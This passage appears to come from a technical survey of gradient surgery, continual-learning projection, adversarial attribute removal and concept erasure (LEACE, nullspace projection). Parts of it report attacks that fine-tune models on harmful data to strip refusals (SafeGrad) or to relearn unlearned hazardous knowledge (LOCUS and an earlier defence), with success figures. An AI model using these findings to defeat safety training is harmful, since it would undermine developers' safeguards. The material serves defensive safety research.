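where τ is a negative threshold. The penalty vanishes once u falls below τ. Other terms suppress forbidden answers and preserve ordinary performance.

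This separation is soft in practice because the defence only partly reduced the derivative in the selected units on forbidden examples, and also reduced it on retain data. At release, the derivative's average size was about 24% lower on the forbidden examples used for the defence, 23% lower on new forbidden examples and 11% lower on retain data.

The protection varied accordingly. Li and colleagues attacked each model by fine-tuning it on forbidden facts that the defence had not used, and measured how much of the text they could extract. After five passes over the data, a one-billion-parameter Llama model scored 12.4% with the defence and 16.3% without it. A nine-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 92.9% with the defence and 90.9% without it, so the defence did not protect it.

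The results look much stronger on hazardous biology, where the original seven-billion-parameter model already had the knowledge, but sealing the gradient paths improved on ordinary unlearning by less than one percentage point. After 125 attack steps, the defended model answered 34.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 65.4% for the undefended model and 34.8% for RMU, an unlearning method that does not target these derivatives.

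## Gradient surgery between conflicting tasks

Unlike masks, modules and gates, gradient surgery does not give the undesired signal its own parameters. Every task trains the same shared weights, and the method changes only the direction of the combined update. A developer who uses it for separation has to treat the undesired signal as one of the tasks.

### What projection removes

Let g and h be the gradients of two tasks. A small step −ηh, which lowers the second task's loss, changes the first task's loss by about −η(g·h). If g·h is negative, the step raises the first task's loss, so the gradients conflict. In that case PCGrad ("projecting conflicting gradients"), the method of Yu and colleagues, replaces g with g − (g·h / ‖h‖²)h, the projection from the introduction. It projects h in the same way, using the original g, and adds the two results.

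For separation, only the undesired gradient needs correcting. Suppose the wanted gradient is (1, 0) and the undesired one is (−1, 2). Their inner product is −1, so projection changes the undesired gradient to (0, 2), which has about 89% of its original length. To first order, a step against the original undesired gradient with learning rate η raises the wanted loss by η and lowers the undesired loss by 5η. After projection, the step leaves the wanted loss unchanged and lowers the undesired loss by 4η. In general, projection keeps a fraction 1 − cos²φ of the reduction in the undesired loss, where φ is the angle between the original gradients.

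Projection thus protects the wanted task from first-order harm, but it does not keep the undesired signal out of the shared weights. Undesired gradients of (0, 2) or (1, 2) would reach those weights unchanged, because neither conflicts with the wanted gradient (1, 0). Projection removes the whole undesired signal only when the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

Further training doesn't close this gap. As long as the wanted gradient is not zero, the combined update moves the model along it. Once it is zero, there is nothing to project against, so the undesired gradient is applied in full. The toy line from the introduction starts in that state because it already fits both retain points, so its first update moves the intercept to 0.8, as in ordinary training. If the model also had an x² term, training could converge only to 1 + 0.5x − 0.5x², which fits the forget point and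 both retain points exactly. A large network usually has enough spare parameters for something similar to happen.

### From sign masks to weighted sums

The relatives of PCGrad differ in how strictly they treat a conflict. The hardest is GradDrop, which Chen, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Just Pick a Sign*, apply to individual values, usually the activations just before the output layers. Where the tasks' gradients disagree in sign, GradDrop keeps either all the positive ones or all the negative ones. It keeps the positive ones with probability

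P = ½ × (1 + sum of the gradients / sum of their absolute values).

For gradients of 7 and −3, P is 0.7. The average update is 0.7 × 7 − 0.3 × 3 = 4, which equals the plain sum, so the separation in each update disappears on average. An optional "leak" setting softens the mask by letting a fixed share of a task's gradient through.

PCGrad comes next, since it removes the whole conflicting component but nothing else. GradVac makes the amount adjustable. In *Gradient Vaccine*, Wang, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2020) trained translation models on many languages and found that related languages had more similar gradients. Many pairs had a positive cosine, so PCGrad never acted on them. GradVac sets a target cosine for each pair, based on a running average of their past similarity, and adds enough of one gradient to the other to reach it. A target of 0 gives PCGrad's projection, and a negative target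 removes only part of the conflict. In the example above, a target of −0.2 would remove 59% of the conflicting component. The 2 in the second coordinate stays the same whatever the target, because GradVac only adds multiples of the wanted gradient.

CAGrad, from Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, starts from the average gradient g₀. It looks for the update d that gives the worst-off task the largest improvement, subject to

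‖d − g₀‖ ≤ c‖g₀‖.

With c = 0, CAGrad is ordinary averaging, and a larger c lets the update depart further from the average. CAGrad protects whichever task would gain least, which could be the undesired one. The softest method is a weighted sum, which multiplies each task's gradient by a constant.

The table applies each method to the same two gradients. The last two columns give the first-order decrease in each loss, in units of η, so a negative number means the loss increases. The CAGrad row shows twice the update to make it comparable with the sums.

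| Method | Combined gradient | Fall in wanted loss | Fall in undesired loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (0, 2) | 0 | 4 |
| GradDrop, at random | (1, 2) or (−1, 2) | 1 or −1 | 3 or 5 |
| PCGrad, both gradients corrected | (0.8, 2.4) | 0.8 | 4 |
| Only the undesired gradient corrected | (1, 2) | 1 | 3 |
| GradVac on the undesired gradient, target 0.5 | (2.15, 2) | 2.15 | 1.85 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | (1, 2) | 1 | 3 |
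| Weighted sum, undesired gradient × 0.25 | (0.75, 0.5) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Undesired gradient discarded | (1, 0) | 1 | −1 |

The weighted sum allows far less progress on the undesired task than any form of surgery, but it also reduces progress on the wanted task by a quarter. A hard rule that blocks only one direction can therefore let through more of the undesired signal than a soft rule that weakens every direction. Standard PCGrad is a poor choice for separation because it also removes the part of the wanted gradient that opposes the undesired one.

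A parameter mask that reserved the second parameter for the undesired signal would also produce the update (1, 2). The developer could then delete that parameter, whereas gradient surgery doesn't set aside a parameter to delete.

### Hard and scaled projection in continual learning

In continual learning, a network learns tasks one after another and tends to forget the earlier ones. The developer wants to preserve what the network learned from them, so the unwanted part of a new task's gradient is the part that would overwrite it.

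*Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) uses the fact that a linear layer's weight gradient on a batch lies in the space spanned by the layer's inputs. For a layer with output Wx, each example contributes δxᵀ to this gradient, where δ is the gradient with respect to the output. After each task, the method, GPM, stores the main directions of each layer's inputs and removes them from all later gradients. If an update ΔW has no component along an old input x, then ΔW·x = 0 and the layer's output on x stays the same. This protection is stronger than PCGrad's because it holds for steps of any size and does not need a fresh estimate of the old task's gradient. However, it is exact only for inputs that lie entirely within the stored directions.

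The hard rule runs out of room as tasks accumulate. Saha and Roy (2023), in *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection*, say that projection methods forget almost nothing but can learn new tasks poorly. Their softer version gives each stored direction an importance between 0 and 1,

λᵢ = (α + 1)σᵢ / (ασᵢ + σ_max),

where σᵢ measures how strongly the old inputs use direction i, σ_max is the largest such value, and the developer chooses α. The new gradient keeps a share 1 − λᵢ along that direction. The table shows this share for three directions.

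| Strength σᵢ | α = 1 | α = 10 | α very large (GPM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 33% | 8% | 0% |
| 1 | 82% | 45% | 0% |

The strongest direction is always closed to updates, and α sets how quickly the others open. Importance also adds up over tasks, to a maximum of 1, so the soft rule becomes harder over time. With α = 1, the weakest direction in the table gains 0.18 per task if each task uses it equally, so it closes completely after six tasks.

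Saha and Roy report that their method performed better overall than the others they tested, including GPM, on image tasks built from CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet. This suggests that completely blocking a direction can hinder new learning more than it protects old knowledge. The result doesn't apply to keeping hazardous knowledge out, because both rules let a new task learn freely in every direction the old tasks don't use.

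### Separate layers against surgery

Gradient surgery leaves the cause of a conflict in place, so the same tasks may conflict again at the next step. In *Recon*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether separate parameters work better. They trained a fully shared network for a while and counted how often the tasks' gradients conflicted in each layer. They then gave each task its own copy of the layers with the most conflicts and trained the new network from scratch.

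One test used images that each combine a handwritten digit with an item of clothing, and the network had to classify both. In ordinary joint training, the cosine between the two tasks' gradients was below −0.01 in 12.6% of measurements. The table shows how much each method reduced the number of these conflicts.

| Method | Reduction in conflicts |
|---|---|
| PCGrad | 3.7% |
| GradDrop | 7.0% |
| CAGrad | −0.1% |
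| Recon, with ordinary joint training | 69.8% |
| Recon, with PCGrad | 72.2% |

Recon made the model only 1.4% larger. Copying randomly chosen layers instead increased the conflicts by 53%, so the choice of layers matters. Shi and colleagues also found that, within a given architecture, the most conflicted layers were mostly the same across training stages and data sets. These layers are a more stable target than the circuits in *Navigating by Old Maps*, which moved during fine-tuning.

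The largest improvement came on street scenes, where the network labels regions and estimates depth. Compared with separate networks for the two tasks, joint training was 79% worse on average, PCGrad 78%, CAGrad 54% and joint training with Recon 13%. These averages exaggerate the overall difference because they mostly reflect relative depth error, which was 30 with separate networks, 116 with joint training and 43 with joint training and Recon. The region labels were about equally good with every method.

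Partition therefore prevents conflict better than surgery does, but Recon does not measure leakage. Even where it copied the most, 87% of the shared parameters stayed shared and kept learning from both tasks. If one task were undesired, the developer could delete its copies, but whatever the shared layers had learned from that task would remain. Those layers would have few conflicts because most of the undesired gradient there was aligned with the wanted gradient or at right angles to it.

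### Noise, curvature and convergence

Gradient surgery by projection starts when the inner product of the two gradients falls below zero. The update doesn't jump at this threshold, because the component to be removed is zero there and grows gradually. Instability is a more serious concern when the wanted gradient is close to zero, because projection uses only that gradient's direction, which near a minimum is mostly noise from the choice of examples.

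Noise weakens the protection long before that. Suppose a minibatch estimate of the wanted gradient has a cosine of 0.3 with the true one, and the rest of the estimate is random. Projecting against the estimate then removes only about 0.3², or 9%, of the true conflict. Wang and colleagues saw a related effect in translation, where models trained with smaller batches had less similar gradients between languages. Noise also creates false conflicts. If two tasks' true gradients are at right angles, about half of all batches will show one.

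Not every real conflict needs correcting. Performance fell when Shi and colleagues counted even the mildest conflicts in choosing which layers to separate. They argue that some mildly conflicting gradients help the network learn features that both tasks can use.

The optimizer can also undo the effect of the projection. Adam rescales each parameter's step, so the final step may again conflict with the wanted gradient. *Improved optimization strategies for deep Multi-Task Networks* (2021) adds that momentum carries earlier updates for one task into steps meant for another.

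Even an exact projection protects the wanted task only from first-order harm. In the example, a learning rate of 0.1 moves the second parameter by 0.2. If the wanted loss has a curvature of 10 in that direction, this raises the loss by ½ × 10 × 0.2² = 0.2. The wanted task's gradient lowers the loss by only 0.1, so the loss rises overall.

Yu and colleagues prove that PCGrad converges for two tasks with convex losses if the gradient of the summed loss changes smoothly and the learning rate is small enough. The method ends either at the minimum of the summed loss or at a point where the two gradients are exactly opposed, so that projection reduces both to zero. Yu and colleagues expect minibatch noise to prevent the second outcome in practice. But in a model with one parameter, conflicting gradients are always exactly opposed, and Chen, Luong and colleagues observed that PCGrad did not train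 such a model at all.

A second theorem by Yu and colleagues doesn't assume convexity, but it compares only a single PCGrad update with an ordinary one. The PCGrad update is at least as good if the conflict is strong enough given how much the gradients differ in length, the curvature is high and the learning rate is large.

Liu and colleagues prove that CAGrad converges even when the loss is not convex, again assuming smooth gradients and a small enough learning rate. The proof requires c < 1, and its bound grows in proportion to 1/(1 − c²). The bound is 1.3 times as large as for ordinary gradient descent at c = 0.5 and 5.3 times as large at c = 0.9. They also note that PCGrad can stop at any point where neither task can improve without harming the other. In their two-parameter example, PCGrad's stopping point depended on its starting point, and ordinary gradient descent got stuck in two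 of five runs.

CAGrad's convergence guarantee is for the average loss over all the tasks, including the undesired one. That average is the right objective for multi-task learning, but when CAGrad is used for separation, it converges towards a model that has learned what the developer wanted to keep out.

### The dispute over weighted sums

Two papers questioned whether gradient surgery was worth its overhead even for ordinary multi-task learning. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) found that adding up the task losses and using standard regularization and stabilization matched or beat the specialized methods in common supervised and reinforcement-learning tests. The paper suggests that many of those methods work partly as regularizers. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani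 and colleagues, 2022) found in large language and vision experiments that the specialized methods gave no improvement beyond what traditional optimization could achieve.

A little algebra makes these results less surprising. If g·h is negative, let k = −g·h. PCGrad's combined update for two tasks is then

(1 + k/‖g‖²)g + (1 + k/‖h‖²)h.

This is itself a weighted sum, with weights that change at every step. In the example, the weights are 2 on the wanted gradient and 1.2 on the undesired one. For two tasks, GradVac and CAGrad also produce weighted sums. The dispute is therefore whether weights that depend on the current gradients do better than well-chosen constant ones. This argument does not apply to GradDrop because it treats each value separately.

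Some other evidence also points to modest gains. In Wang and colleagues' smaller test, a model trained only to translate English into French scored 41.8 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. A model trained on four languages scored 37.2. PCGrad raised this to 37.7, and the GradVac version with a fixed target raised it to 38.4. The GradVac result recovered only about a quarter of the points lost by sharing the model across languages, though some of that loss may come from limited capacity rather than conflict.

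Later results have not clearly refuted the critics' argument. In *Recon*, PCGrad did slightly worse than joint training on the digit and clothing images, and CAGrad did about as well as joint training. CAGrad did much better than joint training on the street scenes, but joint training gave both tasks equal weight there. The critics' argument concerns tuned weights, so this comparison can't refute it.

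### Protecting refusals during fine-tuning

In language models, gradient surgery has been used for something closer to separation. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, and a few harmful examples in that data can make the model stop refusing dangerous requests. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) computes one gradient from the customer's data and another from a small set of harmful requests with safe answers. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the customer's gradient that points against the safety gradient. It then adds the safety gradient, multiplied by a constant ρ.

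They tested this on 1,000 training examples for classifying film reviews, replacing some with harmful examples. The harmful score is the percentage of the model's answers to 1,000 harmful requests that a separate safety model classified as unsafe. All figures are for Gemma 3 with four billion parameters.

| Method | Harmful score, 5% harmful data | Harmful score, 25% harmful data | Task accuracy, 25% harmful data |
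|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.9 | 53.8 | 94.0% |
| Safety examples mixed into the data | 3.1 | 37.5 | 94.3% |
| SafeGrad | 3.3 | 4.2 | 93.9% |

SafeGrad kept models safe where simple mixing failed, with almost the same task accuracy. It also had a low harmful score on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

But the measured conflict was very small. The average cosine between the two gradients was 0.02 with clean data, −0.05 with 25% harmful data and −0.16 when all the data were harmful. By the formula above, projection at −0.16 still leaves 97% of the customer's first-order progress. The method protects the refusals that the safety set covers, but the model can still learn the content of the harmful examples. The harmful score tests outputs, so it would not detect this.

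Such a small projection is also unlikely to explain the whole improvement. Combining the two steps gives the update g_user + (ρ + k/‖g_safe‖²)g_safe, where k is again the size of the negative inner product. If both gradients have the same length and the cosine is −0.16, projection has the same effect as raising ρ from 1 to 1.16. If the customer's gradient is ten times as long as the safety gradient, it has the same effect as raising ρ to 2.6.

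The choice of safety loss made a large difference. Yi and colleagues train the model to match the original model's full probabilities on the harmful requests, not just the words of the safe answers. With 20% harmful data, the harmful score was 32.7 for mixing, 11.7 for projection with an ordinary loss, and 4.4 for projection with the probability-matching loss. With only ten safety examples and less harmful data, the score was 31.5 with the ordinary loss and 4.6 with the probability-matching loss.

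The drop from 32.7 to 11.7 doesn't isolate the effect of projection either, because SafeGrad uses a batch of safety examples at every update, while mixing spreads 100 of them among the customer's 1,000. Isolating it would require comparing SafeGrad with a tuned weighted sum that uses the same loss and batches but no projection. SafeGrad also used almost four times as much GPU memory and time as ordinary fine-tuning.

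*GradShield* (2026) instead estimates how much each fine-tuning example would reduce the model's safety and filters out the worst ones before training. The model then learns nothing from the excluded examples, whether or not their gradients conflict with the safety gradient. This requires a reliable safety evaluation, and the model trains fully on any harmful example that the evaluation misses. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses orthogonal projection for the reverse purpose, to limit the loss of other abilities during safety training.

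### A location mask combined with projection

A developer can use a mask to limit which weights change and projection to limit the directions in which they change. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, 2026) combines the two in LOCUS, a method for removing hazardous abilities from a finished language model. The roles are reversed here because the developer wants to apply the forgetting gradient, and its undesired part is whatever would damage the model's other abilities.

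To find the location, Das and Roy pair each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic. They swap internal activations within each pair and keep the components where the swap most changes the model's preference for the right answer. From these components, they select the 1% of weights with the largest product of weight and gradient. They then weaken the input directions that best distinguish hazardous from harmless questions, after removing any overlap with directions that ordinary text uses. Finally, they spend 100 steps training the selected weights to forget. Before each step, they project the forgetting gradient off the space of gradients from 16 batches of ordinary data, then mask out the unselected weights.

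The order matters because masking can undo the projection. Suppose the gradient from ordinary data is (1, 1) and the forgetting gradient is (2, 0). Projection turns the forgetting gradient into (1, −1), which is at right angles to (1, 1). If the mask then allows only the first weight to change, the update becomes (1, 0), which is no longer at right angles. Masking first and projecting second gives (1, −1), which changes the second weight even though the mask should keep it fixed. The update would satisfy both the mask and the right-angle condition if the developer first masked the gradients from ordinary data and then projected within the selected weights, but in this example that would leave no update.

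Das and Roy acknowledge the problem and measure the remaining overlap on a scale from 0 (a right angle) to 1 (complete overlap). The masked update averaged 0.028 to 0.035 across three models and never reached 0.06. These values are low, but gradients with millions of entries are often nearly at right angles even without projection. Repeating the measurement without projection would show how much the projection contributed. Das and Roy also train with AdamW, which rescales the update after this measurement.

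LOCUS lowered the average accuracy of the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on hazardous biology, cybersecurity and chemistry questions from 62.1% to 38.9% (guessing gives 25%). The model kept 95.8% of its performance on general tests. Gradient ascent on all the weights, which raises the loss on hazardous questions, lowered accuracy to 39.8% and kept 87.4% of general performance. The individual test scores imply that gradient ascent kept at most 85%, so LOCUS's advantage may be larger than reported.

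Most of this advantage comes from the localization step. Removing it hurt results the most on all three models, while removing the projection of the forgetting gradient hurt them the least. In a related comparison at about 43% accuracy on the hazardous questions, avoiding the directions that matter for general performance raised retention only from 94.8% to 95.7%. The benefit grew as the forgetting became stronger.

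LOCUS slowed relearning but did not prevent it. Das and Roy fine-tuned the Qwen3 models on 100 hazardous biology questions. After 25 steps, the LOCUS model answered 44.5% of the test questions correctly, compared with 61.0% for the gradient-ascent model. After 100 steps, the figures were 58.4% and 64.5%. The original model had scored 64.8%.

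## Adversarial removal of features

Gradient routing and gradient surgery work when the undesired signal comes from separate examples or a separate task, but information about a protected attribute is usually mixed in with the desired signal. In a job application, the same sentences that describe the applicant's experience also carry traces of the applicant's sex, so every application trains the network on both. Adversarial removal therefore acts on the network's representation and tries to change it so that the attribute cannot be recovered from it.

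### One gradient with its sign reversed

The method trains three networks together. An encoder turns the input into a representation h, a task classifier predicts the task label from h, and an adversary predicts the unwanted attribute z from h. The encoder and task classifier are the kept parameters. The developer discards the adversary after training, but this is not ablation in the earlier sense, because the adversary never contributed to the model's answers.

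Ganin and colleagues write the objective as

E = L_task − λ × L_adv,

where L_task and L_adv are the losses of the task classifier and the adversary. The encoder and the task classifier minimize E, while the adversary maximizes it by lowering its own loss. With a learning rate η, an encoder parameter θ follows

θ ← θ − η(∂L_task/∂θ − λ × ∂L_adv/∂θ).

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) implements this with the gradient reversal layer described in the introduction, which here multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ before it reaches the encoder. A single backward pass therefore trains the adversary with a mask weight of 1 and the encoder with a mask weight of −λ.

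The result is a soft penalty that covers only what the current adversary can decode. A linear adversary, for example, computes a score u·h + b and converts it into a probability p that z is 1. The gradient of its loss with respect to h is (p − z)u, so the encoder receives −λ(p − z)u. This gradient is parallel to u, so the penalty does not act in any direction at right angles to u.

For example, let h consist of two numbers, each 1 or −1 at random, and let z be 1 when the two are equal. The average of h is then the same for both values of z, so a linear adversary minimizes its expected loss by setting u = 0, which ignores h. The encoder receives no penalty, however large λ is, although a small nonlinear network could predict z from h without error. A nonlinear adversary would find this pattern, but the encoder is still not penalized for keeping patterns that the adversary has failed to learn.

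The penalty also rewards the encoder for making the adversary wrong, even if the encoder removes no information about z. If the encoder swaps its codes for the two values of z, the adversary's loss rises far above that of a random guess, but z is still as easy to recover from the codes as before. Once the adversary learns the swapped codes, the penalty rewards the encoder for swapping them again.

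Partial removal can be enough to make a network trained on one kind of image work on another, which was the goal of Ganin and colleagues. When they moved a network from plain handwritten digits to digits blended into colour photographs, adversarial training raised its accuracy from 52% to 77% without any labels for the new images. Hiding an attribute from everyone who might look for it is a much stricter requirement.

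### What a fresh classifier recovers

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether the method meets that requirement. They trained a one-layer recurrent encoder on tweets to predict either positive or negative sentiment, labelled using emojis they had removed from the text, or whether the tweet had mentioned another user. The attributes to be removed were the tweet author's race, gender and age, each with two values. They balanced the data so that guessing would score 50% on every task and attribute.

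After training, they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, to predict the attribute from the encoder's representations. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same training and test messages. The last two columns of the table show the attacker's accuracy.

| Task and attribute | Task accuracy, no adversary | Task accuracy, with adversary | Attribute recovered, no adversary | Attribute recovered, with adversary |
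|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 67.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 81.2% | 81.5% | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 77.5% | 75.6% | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 74.7% | 72.5% | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary's final accuracy was within four percentage points of 50% in all four settings, so a developer who watched only the adversary would have concluded that the attribute was almost gone. Adversarial training removed 59% of the above-chance signal in the first row and only 16% in the third, as measured by the attacker's accuracy, which is a measure of decoder leakage.

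Overfitting does not explain the gap. On 166,000 new messages, the attacker recovered race from the sentiment encoder with 59.7% accuracy, higher than on the original test messages. Attackers also succeeded on held-out parts of the data that the encoder and adversary had trained on.

Elazar and Goldberg then tried to strengthen the adversary. On sentiment and race, enlarging its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000 never helped. Raising λ to 3 increased the attacker's accuracy to 60.2%, and at 5 the encoder no longer learned the sentiment task. Using five adversaries with different random starting points lowered the attacker's accuracy to 54.8%, the best result for this pair, but with ten, training on the main task failed. Larger adversaries helped with gender and age, though the best size differed for each. No setting prevented leakage completely.

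It is not settled why an attacker with no more capacity than the adversary does so much better. One likely reason is that the adversary is trained against an encoder that changes at every step, while the attacker is trained on a fixed one. Word frequency also seems to matter, since the messages whose writers' race the attackers identified most consistently contained rarer words, which had received few updates during training. Elazar and Goldberg combined parts of different encoders and traced most of the leakage to the recurrent network rather than the word embeddings.

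The race labels came from a model that used the author's location and words, so language was unusually predictive of race in these data, which makes race a hard case for adversarial removal. But the adversary removed an even smaller share of the signal for gender and age, whose labels came from people's profiles.

### Tests on newer language models

The finding has held up on larger networks. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) compared several removal methods on BERT, a language model, fine-tuned for each task. The methods included adversarial scrubbing, which fine-tunes the model against an adversary. The paper used several nonlinear classifiers to try to recover the removed attribute from each representation, and reported the highest accuracy. After the best earlier method, classifiers still predicted race with accuracy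 12 to 13 percentage points above chance on the Twitter tasks, and gender 14 points above chance on a set of short biographies labelled by profession.

Their own method replaces the adversary with a fixed measure of statistical dependence, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). HSIC adds up the squared covariances between smooth functions of the representation and functions of the attribute. With a suitable choice of functions, it is zero only if the representation and the attribute are independent. The developer can compute it directly from a batch, so there is no second network that could fall behind in training. When applied in repeated rounds, the method reduced all the attackers' performance to near chance.

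This is still a soft penalty, and it can remove useful information along with the undesired attribute. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) reports results for erasing gender from BERT representations of biographies. When gender accuracy falls to about 56%, roughly chance, the method of Akbari and colleagues keeps a profession accuracy of 56% without profession labels and 61% with them, while the paper's own method keeps about 74%. The paper's method combines the HSIC penalty with a decoder that must rebuild the original representation from the cleaned one plus the attribute, which penalizes the encoder for discarding anything else.

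On a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the alternative kept 76% profession accuracy, with gender accuracy at 57%. On a one-billion-parameter Llama model, it kept 81% profession accuracy, but gender accuracy was also higher, at 63%. Simai and colleagues prove that perfect reconstruction and exact independence would together make the attribute impossible to recover. The proof assumes that everything else in the text is independent of the attribute, which can't be true of biographies in which some professions are mostly male and others mostly female. Their simulations suggest that small violations of this assumption do little harm.

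Both methods clean a language model's representations but leave its weights unchanged, so anyone who has the weights can skip the cleaning step.

### Why the two networks circle each other

Adversarial training can be unstable even when both networks are tiny. Take the game f(x, y) = xy, where x stands for how strongly the encoder shows the attribute and y for the weight the adversary gives it. The encoder tries to lower f and the adversary tries to raise it. If both move at once, as they do with a gradient reversal layer,

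x ← x − ηy  and  y ← y + ηx.

The updates would stop only at (0, 0), where the encoder exposes none of the feature and the adversary uses none of the encoder's output. They never reach it because each step multiplies x² + y² by exactly 1 + η², so the point spirals outward. Smaller steps slow this divergence but do not reverse it. With η = 0.1, the distance from (0, 0) grows by about 64% in 100 steps. With η = 0.01, it grows by 5% over 1,000 steps, which cover about the same stretch of the spiral.

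y passes through zero whenever x is furthest from zero, so the adversary detects nothing when the attribute is most exposed. This may partly explain why the accuracy of Elazar and Goldberg's adversary fluctuated around 50% while attackers did better, although a game with two numbers can't establish that.

Weight decay and other forces also pull real networks towards an equilibrium. If each step also shrinks x and y by a fraction 0.1η, training converges at η = 0.1 but still diverges at any η above about 0.2. Multiplying the encoder's gradient by λ lowers this limit to about 0.2/λ, and k adversaries that read the same feature lower it as much as λ = k does. This matches Elazar and Goldberg's failures with a large λ and with ten adversaries.

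### Better solvers and a gradual λ

Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Adversarial Training*, analyse the full method as a game between three networks. Near an equilibrium, the joint updates combine a pull of strength a with a rotation of strength b. With infinitely small steps, the networks converge whenever there is a pull in every direction. With gradient descent and b larger than a, they converge only if

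η < 2a / (b² − a²).

In one of the paper's examples, a is 3 and b is about 99, so the formula gives a limit of about 0.0006. (The paper prints 0.0062, which is ten times too high by its own formula.) A strong adversary therefore requires very small steps.

Their remedy is a more accurate solver from the Runge–Kutta family. The simplest version takes a trial step, computes the gradients again at the new point, and then moves from the original point by the average of the two:

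w ← w − (η/2) × (v(w) + v(w − ηv(w))),

where w holds all the parameters and v(w) all the gradients, including the reversed one. In the xy game with η = 0.1, this reduces the growth over 100 steps from 64% to about 0.1%. It still can't converge there, because that game has no pull.

On a standard benchmark where models train on computer-drawn objects and are tested on photographs, the solver raised accuracy from 71.7% to 73.8%. With a stronger adversarial method, it raised accuracy from 72.9% to 76.4% and cut the number of steps from 29,500 to 10,500, though each step took up to twice as long. In a smaller test on digits, Adam was the least stable of the usual optimizers and plain gradient descent the most stable. This is a concern for language models, which usually train with a relative of Adam. Acuna and colleagues measured accuracy on the new images but did not train fresh classifiers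 to detect the domain, so their results show that better solvers make training steadier but don't show whether they reduce decoder leakage.

A cheaper precaution is to introduce the penalty gradually. In their larger experiments, Ganin and colleagues set

λ = 2 / (1 + e^(−10p)) − 1,

where p rises from 0 to 1 over training. The weight starts at 0, reaches 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 by the halfway point. Only the encoder's gradient follows this schedule. The adversary trains at full strength from the start, so by the time its gradient matters it has learned something, and the encoder does not react to its early noise. The learning rate meanwhile falls to about a sixth of its initial value, which should also help against rotation. Ganin and colleagues did not tune the schedule for λ. For small networks they used a constant between 0.01 and 1, and Elazar and Goldberg's default was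 a constant 1.

### Deleting a direction instead

The hard alternative needs no contest between networks. The developer takes a finished representation, finds the directions that carry the attribute and sets them to zero. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, do this by iterative nullspace projection. They train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from a representation x. If its weights are w, they replace x by

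x − (w·x / ‖w‖²)w,

which makes that classifier useless. Other directions may still carry the attribute, so they train another classifier on the result, delete its direction too, and repeat.

In a test on word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words, 35 rounds of removal lowered a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting whether a word had a strong male or female association from 100% to 49.3%. A network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. Another nonlinear classifier, a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, did no better than chance on the same vectors, so one classifier's failure is weak evidence that others would fail.

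Repeated projection also deletes more than necessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection, along the difference between the two groups' average vectors, hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as the 35 rounds did. The single projection also disturbed the remaining relations between words less.

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) explains why removing one direction can be enough. It proves that a representation prevents all linear predictors from recovering an attribute if and only if every group has the same average representation. A linear predictor's average output is then the same for every group. If the loss is convex, meaning that the loss of an average of two predictions is never more than the average of their losses, replacing the varying outputs with that common average cannot raise the expected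 loss. So for any convex loss, no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess.

Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), makes the averages equal while changing the representation as little as possible. For an attribute with two values, it amounts to

r(x) = x − d × [dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d],

where d is the difference between the two group averages, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix of the representation. The formula needs no gradient descent, so there is nothing to oscillate or diverge. On BERT's biographies, LEACE brought linear gender prediction to chance and lowered profession accuracy only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

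Because the change is so small, Belrose and colleagues could apply LEACE to the input of every layer of a language model. They fitted it to the first layer's input, passed the edited activations on, and repeated this for each later layer. Iterative projection at every layer would have made the model output gibberish. Even with LEACE, removing the distinction between nouns, verbs and other parts of speech raised the loss of a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Deleting random directions left it at 0.69. A hard method can remove a feature cleanly and still badly damage the model if the task depends on that feature.

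### What the linear guarantee leaves open

The guarantee covers expected loss but not accuracy. Suppose one group has the value −2 a third of the time and 1 otherwise, while the other has 2 a third of the time and −1 otherwise. Both averages are 0, so the condition holds, yet the rule "positive means the first group" is right two thirds of the time. An attacker who trains a linear classifier by logistic regression would not find this rule, because the classifier that minimizes the logistic loss gives everyone the same score. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about ranking-based measures. They add that the guarantee holds exactly only on the data used to compute the averages, so it may not hold exactly on new data.

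LEACE's guarantee does not cover nonlinear classifiers. In the earlier example with two random numbers, both groups have the average (0, 0), so LEACE would change nothing, and a nonlinear classifier would still identify the attribute perfectly. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can prevent every nonlinear classifier from recovering the attribute without destroying other information, unless the developer knows in detail how the data arose. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) gets closer by learning a projection that matches the groups' whole distributions instead of only their averages. Keeping fewer dimensions in the projection makes the attribute harder to recover but also removes more of the other information.

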